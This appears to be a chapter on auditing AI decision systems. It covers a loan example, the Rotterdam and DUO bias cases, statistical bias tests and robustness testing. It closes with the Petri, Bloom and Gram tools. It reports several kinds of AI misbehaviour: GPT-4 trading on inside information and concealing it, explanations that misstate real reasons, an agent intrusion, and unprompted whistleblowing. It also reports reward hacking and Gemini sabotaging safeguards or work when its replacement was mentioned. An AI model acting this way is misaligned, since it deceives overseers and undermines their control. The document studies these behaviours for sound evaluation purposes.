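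An explanation from the model that made the decision isn't much more reliable. Ren and colleagues rank evidence as a financial auditor would. From weakest to strongest, they list the system's own reasons and stated confidence, internal logs, replays and tests, inspection of the model's internals, and records from outsiders such as exchanges and brokers. *Strategic Deception*, an experiment in their survey, put GPT-4 in the role of a trader and gave it inside information. In most runs the model traded on it, and it usually concealed this from its manager. AlMarri and colleagues, whom the survey also cites, found that models' accounts of which inputs mattered in financial tasks did not match the inputs that had driven their answers.

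Storing an explanation in a hash chain proves only that the model gave it at the time. Explanations are still worth collecting because they suggest what to test, as the letter did here.

The auditor can now report that the language model missed one of two payslips and that the March version of the decision model approves the applicant when given her true income. Each statement should cite the record that supports it. Ren and colleagues propose the same rule for an audit AI that drafts such findings. The audit AI would have read-only access and come from a different model family, and a person would check the cited records and sign the report.

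The report should also list what remains unknown. Nobody can tell from these records whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, or why the lender's developers included postcode. The auditor can't tell from one file how many other people with two jobs the lender has refused by mistake.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists carried out an unusually thorough reconstruction of this kind in the Netherlands. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some investigations included home visits, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

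Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the material and published its findings with WIRED magazine in March 2023. It sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, but only Rotterdam gave it this much access. The city first sent the source code for training the model, the list of variables, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It later released the trained model, after months of negotiation.

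Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the real data, without names or postcodes, in the code of the file that displayed the charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are even less forthcoming.

The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It passed them through 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other. They then ran the model on both copies and compared each person's two scores. They tested the other inputs in a similar way and repeated the tests on synthetic data.

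Changing only gender raised women's scores by almost 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and made them 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. The real women in the data scored only 0.01 higher than the real men, because other differences partly offset the effect of gender. Age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest people scoring highest.

The language results show why related inputs need testing together. People who had not passed the city's Dutch requirement were just over 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had passed it 720 days earlier. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch ability at once, the ratio rose to about 2.2. A profile combining several traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

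These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher score was a mistake. The city withheld the outcomes of past fraud investigations, so the reporters couldn't compare error rates. Their altered data probably included some unlikely people, such as people over 60 with young children. The tests also covered only the 2020 and 2021 versions of the model, which the city had retrained every year. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had suspended the model in 2021 after failing to remove the bias.

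The people the model scored were in a much worse position than the reporters. According to WIRED's account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Someone who doesn't know a model was involved has no reason to ask for its records.

### Reconstructing thousands of actions

An agent can take thousands of actions in a single task, too many for people to examine quickly. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, they left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse the whole log. In hours instead of days, the analysing agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab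 agent intrusion* (2026) later put the total at 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters.

The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. An auditor who may have to analyse an attack should have such a model ready.

The disclosure gives no error rate for the reconstruction. Other evidence suggests caution, because even an accurate timeline may not show which action caused the damage. On Who&When, a test that uses failed runs by teams of agents, the best method in Ren and colleagues' survey identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

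Hugging Face's log also covered only its own side of the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the company did not know which model was behind the attack, and that OpenAI provided more details five days after the first disclosure. The security site Breached.company (2026) reports that later investigations counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which took part in the attack. An auditor investigating an agent should therefore ask for records from both the organisation that ran it and the systems it reached.

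### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

If the lender has customers in the EU, the AI Act will require it to keep some of these records. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires.

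Six months is short for this purpose. If an applicant was refused in March and complained in October, the lender might already have lawfully deleted the evidence, unless another law required longer storage. The Act also doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness. US rules for brokers are stricter about alteration, as Ren and colleagues explain. Brokers who keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate an altered or deleted original.

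Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This doesn't entitle the applicant to the model or a replay, but a lender that can't reconstruct the refusal will struggle to explain it to her accurately.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The lender's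 system is stand-alone, so its logging duties begin in December 2027.

The starting date for explanations is less clear. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the logging duties, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the delay covers it. The lender would be safer preparing now to explain its refusals, which also means keeping the logs now.

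## Searching for systematic bias

The applicant with two part-time jobs may have been unlucky, or the lender's system may misread the payslips of most people like her. To find out, the auditor has to compare many decisions. If the auditor suspects that a particular trait matters, such as sex or ethnicity, they can use a standard statistical test. Bias against a group that nobody thought to check is harder to find, and a search wide enough to find it will also turn up differences that arose by chance.

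### Comparing approval rates

The simplest test compares how often the system approves each group. A New York City law on hiring software requires auditors to report this comparison as an impact ratio. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines it as:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

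Suppose the lender approves 30% of applicants in one group and 24% in another (all the lender's figures in this section are invented). The ratio is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80, the lowest value that passes the four-fifths rule. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls this rule the dominant US legal test for this kind of disparity. New York's rule sets no minimum ratio.

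The ratio takes no account of how many people are in each group. For that, the auditor needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the gap between two rates. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants and approval rates p₁ and p₂, then:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so the gap of 6 points is about three standard errors. If the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 400 samples. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error is 4.4 points and the same gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in six samples. The true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from 15 points to 3 points in the other direction. The ratio is 0.80 in both cases, but the smaller sample is too small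 to show that the system treats the groups differently.

The auditor can work out beforehand how many applicants to compare. Researchers often test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 24% at this level, the auditor needs about 850 applicants per group. Detecting a gap half as large, between 30% and 27%, requires about 3,500 per group.

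One of DCWP's examples shows how unstable the ratio is for small groups. It divides 168 job applicants into 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, and counts how many in each score above the overall median. Two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above it, so their ratio is 0.67. If a third had, the ratio would have been 1.00.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Four people out of 168 are 2.4%, so the rule doesn't let an auditor leave out a group that small. At the lender, the same rule would let an auditor leave out a group of 15,000 applicants, enough to measure the approval rate to within one percentage point. The precision of a measured rate depends much more on the number of people in the group than on the group's share of the total. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the city has set no specific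 requirement for statistical significance.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 500,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be more than two standard errors, although the impact ratio would be above 0.99. An audit report should therefore give the gap and its plausible range as well as the ratio.

### Matched pairs

A gap in approval rates may exist because one group has lower incomes or more debt. To separate these causes, the auditor can take a real application, make a copy that differs in one trait, and submit both versions. Pairs in which both versions get the same decision don't favour either version, so the auditor counts only the pairs in which the decisions differ. Suppose the system approves only the first version in b pairs and only the second in c pairs. If the trait has no systematic effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test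 measures how far apart they are, in standard errors:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

For example, an auditor runs 2,000 pairs, and the decisions differ in 90 of them. In 60 of these the system approves only the first version, and in 30 only the second, so z is 3.2. The net effect is 30 decisions out of 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor compared two separate groups of 2,000 people instead, a gap of 1.5 points would be only about one standard error. Comparing pairs is more sensitive because both versions have the same income, debts and history.

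The lender's decision model has no randomness, so even one changed decision proves that it responds to the trait. The test then shows whether the changes mostly go in one direction. The language model that reads payslips can give different outputs by chance. It also receives the applicant's name, which the decision model never receives, so the auditor can give it the same payslip under different names and compare the incomes it reports.

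Matched pairs can't reveal a bias that works through a proxy. The decision model doesn't take ethnicity as an input, so two applications that differ only in ethnicity get the same decision. But if the model marks down a postcode where many members of a minority live, their approval rate will still be lower. An auditor therefore also needs to compare approval rates between groups, though a difference in those rates may have a cause other than bias.

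### Fixing the measure beforehand

Equal approval rates are one possible standard. Another is that the system should make mistakes equally often in each group, and the two can conflict. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of every 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and make no mistakes in either group, but its impact ratio would be 0.67. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who wouldn't. Real lenders make mistakes, but they face the same conflict whenever repayment rates differ.

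An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that the system passes, or one that it fails. Before opening the data, the auditor should write down the measure, the groups and the size of gap that would count as a finding. The choice of measure depends partly on the law and partly on what the records contain. Without repayment records for refused applicants, for example, the lender's auditor can't fully measure how often the lender wrongly refuses people in each group.

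### Choosing each query to learn the most

Suppose the auditor finds that the system approves men more often than women, and wants to know which applicants account for the gap. Querying the system about random applicants wastes effort on cases whose results the auditor could already predict. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (September 2026), Ajarra and Basu propose a method that chooses, during the audit, which queries to make.

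Each query consists of one man and one woman. The operator doesn't report the two decisions, only the difference between them: +1 if the system approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. A bias probe is a rule that predicts this answer for any pair, for example "+1 if both earn less than £2,000 a month, otherwise 0". The method has five steps:

1. Start with a large set of probes that might describe the system.
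2. Draw a pair at random from a pool of applications.
3. If all the remaining probes predict the same answer for that pair, skip it.
4. If they disagree, send the query and discard every probe that predicted the wrong answer. Whatever the answer is, at least one probe goes.
5. At the end of the pool, take a remaining probe and use it to calculate the overall gap and the incomes, ages or other features at which the gap is largest.

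Ajarra and Basu tested the method on three public datasets, including German credit records. After 1,000 queries, its estimates of the gap were generally more accurate than those from random sampling or from building a copy of the model, although when the copy happened to be exact, its estimates had almost no error. On US data about reoffending, the probe showed larger racial gaps among people with several previous arrests.

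The method is also meant to protect the operator's trade secrets, since the auditor never sees individual decisions. This protection is only partial because an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions in the pair.

Because an operator might also lie, a second version of the method sends several similar pairs and takes the most common answer. In one test, an operator who could falsify each answer with a probability of 40% raised the error only from 0.019 to 0.021. But this version assumes that every answer is more likely to be true than false. An operator who lied every time about one district would defeat it, so the auditor should also compare the answers with production records.

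The auditor has to name the groups at the start. The method can show that the gap between men and women is widest among low earners, but it will not reveal that the system disadvantages seasonal workers unless the auditor has named them as a group.

### Clustering and the Dutch student grants

Auditors often don't know applicants' ethnicity. EU privacy law restricts the collection of such data. The AI Act may allow collection where strictly necessary to detect bias, but it is still unclear how the two laws interact. In New York, DCWP does not allow auditors to use software to guess applicants' ethnicity. An auditor can instead group people by other characteristics and look for groups with unusual results, as researchers did in a Dutch case.

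From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-grant agency DUO used a formula to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Its main inputs were type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. A 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from home normally got a risk score of 78 if enrolled in the lowest level of vocational education, which counted as high risk, but 52 if enrolled at university, which did not. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to the legal information service DataGuidance.

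In 2023, lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background. DUO then commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, which used totals from the national statistics office on students' origins. In 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

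A later study asked whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origins. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, several of them from Algorithm Audit, used the records of 214,599 students from 2014. Their method works as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the students and put the rest in one cluster.
2. Pick the cluster in which the outcome, high risk or not, varies most. Split it into two groups of students with similar education, age and distance from home.
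3. Keep the split if both groups are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than that of the original cluster.
4. Repeat until no more splits qualify.
5. Assign the students set aside in step 1 to the nearest cluster, and test whether each cluster's high-risk rate differs from everyone else's.

The result was three clusters. The researchers then used the statistics office's totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

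| Typical students | Number | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

By these estimates, about 35% of students with a non-European background were in the high-risk cluster, compared with 12% of other students. The difference in risk also appeared among the students set aside, where the formula rated 49% of that cluster and 14% of everyone else as high risk.

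The clustering largely rediscovered the scoring formula, because it used only the three characteristics that were already in it. Anyone who read the scoring table could see that vocational students living near home got high scores. Showing an ethnic disparity still required data on the students' origins, which the clustering was meant to do without. Clustering should be more useful for a system like the lender's, whose 40 inputs may combine in ways that nobody can read from a table. Even then, someone has to find out who the people in a suspicious cluster are. Holstege and colleagues call the method a starting point for assessment by human experts.

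The lender's auditor could obtain data on origins the same way. The statistics office supplied totals for each combination of education, age and distance, without identifying any student's background. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

Holstege and colleagues compared how often the formula rated students as high risk, rather than how often its ratings were right. A high-risk rating itself exposed students to harm, and DUO had established the facts for only 3,179 students.

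Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports figures from the statistics office showing that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often, even when their risk scores were low. An audit of the formula alone would have missed this disparity. At the lender, staff may override the system, so the auditor should compare final decisions as well as the model's.

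### Letting a language model propose the traits

A language model can suggest traits that no auditor had thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that makes such suggestions and tests them without human help. They applied it to seven language models that made decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications and worked as follows:

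1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30, without seeing any decisions, and lists traits that might influence the outcome.
2. For each trait, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the trait and one that removes it. A judge model rejects traits whose versions differ in other ways. This removed 42% of the suggestions.
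3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the changed decisions lean one way. The number of applications grows in stages, and testing stops early if the result is already clear or a finding has become very unlikely.
4. The system discards any trait that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs whose decisions differ, because the researchers were looking for influences that the models do not admit.

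Five of the seven models favoured women applying for loans, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal writing style. The system found these language and style biases without being told to look for them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other, without giving religion as a reason.

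Arcuschin and colleagues also planted 40 hidden biases in one model through secret instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants. The system found 34 of them and got the direction right each time. When the researchers repeated the loan test five times on another model, the system found a gender bias every time and the preference for proficient English four times.

These are good results for a search, but each finding needs a second test. For about a third of the biases the system reported, the 95% range for the size of the effect includes zero. The judge model also accepted some odd applicants, such as a Miguel Garcia whose application said he was Hindu, and the audited model might react to the unusual combination as much as to the religion. The system tests only traits that the language model suggests or people add, so the lender's auditor should add some based on complaints from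 applicants.

The lender's auditor should also leave out step 4. That filter suits research into whether models reveal their reasons, but the auditor needs to detect a penalty for informal writing even when the lender applies it openly. In the study, the filter removed many statistically significant effects.

The method in this form suits language models that read text. It could test the lender's payslip reader, but the decision model takes only numbers. For that model, the auditor could ask a language model to suggest combinations of inputs, such as two jobs and a recent change of address, and then compare approval rates using ordinary statistical code.

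### The price of a wide search

Suppose the auditor tests 100 subgroups, each at the 5% level, and the system has no bias at all. About five of the tests will raise a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. Real searches can be much wider. If the auditor divides each of the decision model's 40 inputs into high and low values, every pair of inputs gives four subgroups. Testing all 3,120 of these subgroups would produce about 156 false alarms.

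Clustering algorithms compare many possible groups and keep those with unusual results, so this problem is easy to overlook when the auditor seems to test only two or three groups. Holstege and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data that contained no bias. The clusters differed substantially on the data used to form them, but the differences disappeared on data the algorithm hadn't seen.

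One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 subgroups, each test has to meet a 0.05% level, which requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. The lender's gap of 6 points, with 1,000 applicants in each group, is three standard errors, which would be convincing in a single test but not in one of 100. To keep an 80% chance of detecting this gap, the auditor would need about 2,000 applicants per group instead of the 850 needed for a single test.

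The other remedy is to test on a fresh sample. The auditor searches half of the decisions freely, chooses the five most suspicious subgroups, and tests only those five on the other half. Each test must then be significant at the 1% level, which takes a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. A 6-point gap between two groups of 1,000 would pass if it appeared again. But each stage has only half the data, and a real bias left off the shortlist is never tested. A lender with 1,000,000 decisions a year usually has enough data for this. For a group with only 400 applicants a year, the auditor may have to wait for the next year's decisions.

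A fresh sample also gives a better estimate of how large a bias is. An effect is more likely to pass a strict test if chance made it look larger in the sample tested, so the effects that pass tend to be overestimated. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests leave out borderline findings. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the ones they found.

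Both remedies depend on a complete count of the tests. An audit AI can run thousands in a night, and if its report lists only the five that succeeded, readers can't judge them. The audit AI should log each test before running it. Arcuschin and colleagues set a good example by counting every trait that entered testing, including those they later dropped.

### Flagging single decisions

A finding about a group doesn't identify the people whom the bias harmed. Barach's method, published in August 2026, tries to do this for hiring. The auditor gives the system an application, then changes the protected traits and their known stand-ins to the values of the most favoured group and runs it again. The difference in score is:

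Δ = score of the real application − score of the changed application

If the decision also changes, the method flags it. Barach tested the method on models he had trained on public data. One used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a substitute for a hiring system. Changing sex, race and age altered 8% of its decisions and turned a rejection into an acceptance for 0.9% of people. The 5% of decisions with the largest Δ included 55% of the people whose rejections became acceptances, compared with only 6% when Barach reviewed 5% of decisions chosen by group membership.

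This comparison makes the ranking look more useful than it is. Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes in this test, so the two runs that produce Δ already identify every such decision, and an auditor could list them without ranking them. The study also can't show whether people who examined the cases would agree that the decisions were unfair.

Barach acknowledges that the method can't detect stand-ins it isn't given. When he reversed every flagged decision in the census test, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.80. Education and working hours, which he had classed as legitimate qualifications, also differ between men and women.

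The method would also have missed the applicant whom the lender refused in March if the auditor had listed only postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. A new postcode got her approved only when combined with a longer time at her address.

The auditor can look for stand-ins by checking how well each input, and each combination of inputs, predicts membership of a protected group. In the DUO data, students with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents. But an input that predicts ethnicity may also predict repayment, as income often does. Whether the lender may use it is then a legal question, and the auditor should report the evidence for both predictions.

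### When the audit AI has the same bias

A language model that proposes traits to test, writes test applications and judges the results can introduce its own bias at each stage. It may never propose a trait that it treats as normal grounds for refusal. When it invents applicants, it may give the women lower salaries, and refusals based on salary would then look like discrimination against women. When it judges the results, it may rate a refusal as more reasonable if the applicant writes informally.

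The audit AI can also hide a bias if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks and those mistakes fall mainly on one group. Suppose the lender's payslip reader gets the income wrong for 50 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 80 of 1,000 in group B. The audit AI rereads the payslips and catches 40 of the mistakes in group A. It also catches 40 in group B, where it misreads the other 40 payslips in the same way as the lender's reader. The report would show 40 mistakes in each group and no sign of bias.

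To test for this, the auditor can take payslips for which people have established the correct income and calculate the audit AI's detection rate separately for each group. Here it catches 80% of the mistakes in group A and 50% in group B. It detected 40 mistakes in each group, so dividing by these rates gives 50 mistakes in group A and 80 in group B. An overall error correlation would not reveal this difference, because it averages the groups together.

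Comparing the system with other companies' models doesn't solve the problem either. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked eight models the same questions and measured how far one model's answers differed from the others'. On topics that are politically sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1's answers stood out when they used it through DeepSeek's own service, but not when Amazon hosted it. Because the method measures differences between models, it can find behaviour peculiar to one company's service but not a bias that all the models share.

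There is some evidence that models from different companies share biases as well as errors. Across six models, Arcuschin and colleagues found 22 unacknowledged gender effects, all in favour of women, and 21 involving race or ethnicity, all in favour of minorities. Those models are more than a year old, and part of the pattern may come from how the researchers' software wrote the test applications.

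The auditor can instead run the matched pairs on the audit AI itself. If the audit AI judges refusal letters, for example, the auditor should give it the same letter and file twice, changing only the applicant's name or writing style, and count how often the AI's verdict changes and in which direction. If the verdicts favour one group, people or ordinary statistical code should take over that part of the audit. Code that only compares approval rates does not use writing style, although the auditor still has to choose which groups to compare.

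People who deal with the system's decisions can suggest groups that neither the auditor nor the audit AI would think of. The discrimination at DUO continued for over ten years before journalists thought to ask the students' lawyers. The lender's auditor could interview debt advisers and read a year of complaints before starting the search.

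## Testing robustness by attack

A bias search mostly concerns people who already apply, while an attack can also test inputs that nobody has submitted yet. The auditor first has to decide what counts as failure. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Anyone claiming robustness has to specify the system or component, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the acceptable result.

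The claim "the lender's system is robust" is therefore too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the payslip reader reports the correct monthly income for at least 95% of payslips photographed with a phone (the 95% is invented for this example). Evidence for that claim would not show that the payslip reader can handle unfamiliar layouts, because a system can be robust under one condition but not another.

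Blurred photographs occur naturally, but forgeries are deliberate, so to test against them the auditor also needs a threat model, which states what attackers know and what they can do. An applicant who forges one payslip sees only one decision. A dishonest broker who submits 200 applications a month (also an invented figure) can learn from the refusals which forgeries work, so a system that catches the applicant's forgery may still miss the broker's.

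Some faults arise between components. Suppose the payslip reader leaves the income blank when a scan is illegible, and the conversion script turns the blank into a zero. The lender then refuses the applicant for having no income, and tests of the decision model alone would never reveal the cause. Outside suppliers can cause similar faults. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to assess 43 requirements drawn from the research literature, and added one on external components and supply chains in response to their comments.

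### The loop of an automated attack

An automated attack repeats four steps:

1. Propose a case that the system might get wrong.
2. Run the system on it.
3. Score the result.
4. Use the score to choose the next case.

Suppose the lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose repayments would take more than half their income. The audit AI writes applications that break this rule and checks whether any are approved. The decision model approves applications that score at least 0.80. If one application scores 0.71 and a variation of it scores 0.77, the audit AI makes its next changes to the variation. It would have learned much less if it had seen only that both were refused. Some of the tests should start from new applications, or the search may keep returning to the first weakness it found.

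Some cases are genuine but awkward, such as poor scans, irregular pay or documents that contradict each other. Others imitate deliberate deception. The auditor can also make a component fail, for example by having the credit bureau's service return nothing. If the operational system is a conversational agent, the audit AI may need to vary a whole exchange, including how a user responds to a refusal.

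When the loop finds a failure, the auditor should rerun the case to see whether the failure repeats, then undo the changes one at a time until only those needed to cause the failure remain. This often shows that hundreds of failing cases have a single cause. Because the loop searches for failures, the share of cases that fail can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### How Petri plays out a scenario

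An auditor can test a loan model with a short program that varies the numbers in an application. Testing how a language model behaves as an agent requires simulating the people and software it interacts with. Petri, which Meridian Labs now maintains, uses a second language model to do this.

The person running the test writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to explore. The auditor model makes a plan, writes the target's instructions, invents tools for the target and plays the user. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach, or write the beginning of the target's reply. A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception, so that people can find and read the most worrying ones.

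Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the target worked inside a fictional organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. Models sometimes tried to report the organisation to outsiders, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. When Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time, models reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act or if the organisation's leaders were not involved. The harmless cases suggest that the models were partly following a familiar story, which an overall score would not have shown.

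Version 2, released in January 2026, was meant to make the scenarios more believable. A further model checks each message the auditor model writes and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to include more background detail. The median drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested was 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the checking model alone and 21.7% with the rewritten instructions alone.

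The changes also made some models overlook the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and were surrounded by mundane material. This is probably why several models' scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative fell. An auditor who sees a score improve after changing a test should check the transcripts to see whether the target still noticed the opportunity.

For version 2, Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions on each target with two different auditor models, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A score of 0.1 for deception doesn't mean that a model deceives one user in ten, because the absolute size of a score depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour at all, and that number is largely arbitrary.

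Version 3 of Petri, from May 2026, separated the auditor from the target and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. It also gained an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the target runs inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with its real instructions and tools, while the auditor model interacts with it as a human user would. This leaves fewer invented details for the target to notice.

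Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor model real instructions, tool definitions and code to make its audits more realistic. Average realism, measured by how hard the audit transcripts were to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audits tested for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but defeats its purpose. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits seem to have produced much the same result, at least for this behaviour.

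The auditor model still usually invents new surroundings for each run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repetitions of a scenario hard to compare. An auditor who wants to know whether an update made a model safer should keep the documents, tools and software the same for both versions.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri can show that a behaviour exists. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that estimates how often it occurs across many scenarios. It works in four stages:

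1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and any examples, and writes an account of what to look for.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model. The project took only a few days. They also compared the judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. That figure may overstate how well it agrees with people, because the researchers refined the judge's instructions partly by studying this model's mistakes.

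The choice of tester can change the result substantially, so a rate from Bloom means little without the settings that produced it. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation and compared its scores with those of the same model without the instruction. The scores differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and by about 6 when other models did. In another, they ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself in decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version of the test, but the order of the other three changed with how much reasoning the tester did.

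Bloom is a poor fit for testing the lender's payslip reader. Bloom suits behaviour that takes judgement to assess, such as flattery, and Gupta and colleagues advise against relying on it where an answer is objectively right or wrong. The auditor can instead check the payslip reader's output against known amounts.

### What Gram found in Gemini models

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) adapted Petri to test whether Google's Gemini models would sabotage work or safeguards when deployed as coding and research agents. In some of the 17 scenarios, a model with bad aims would have a reason to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help with a legitimate task but break a limit that the user had taken for granted.

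The researchers thought that Petri's usual auditor pushed targets too hard, sometimes by starting the target's reply with misaligned reasoning. They therefore ran an "observe" version, in which the auditor model only simulated the surroundings and watched, and a "red team" version, in which it tried to bring out misbehaviour. Their summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulated runs, and in up to 8% with the red-teaming auditor.

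The researchers attribute most of this to what they call overeagerness. Sometimes Gemini recognised that a scenario was fictional and played a misaligned AI. At other times it pursued its goal so single-mindedly that it ignored limits the user had not stated. The second cause is more worrying for real use, because coding agents often receive a goal without a full list of restrictions, and the tendency appeared to grow with the models' capability.

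To separate the causes of the misbehaviour, the researchers built an investigator agent. It recreates a failed run in a fixed environment, checks that the misbehaviour recurs, then removes one element at a time. In one scenario, Gemini was summarising a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. Removing a sentence about wiping its weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Across the study, making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges tended to bring the rate close to zero.

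The sentence may have prompted the model to play a part, in which case the 6.2% is weak evidence about ordinary work. But the result could still matter, because users will also write provocative sentences, by accident or on purpose. When a reader raised this point, one of the researchers replied that a model too sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, since nobody can keep all such phrases out of its input.

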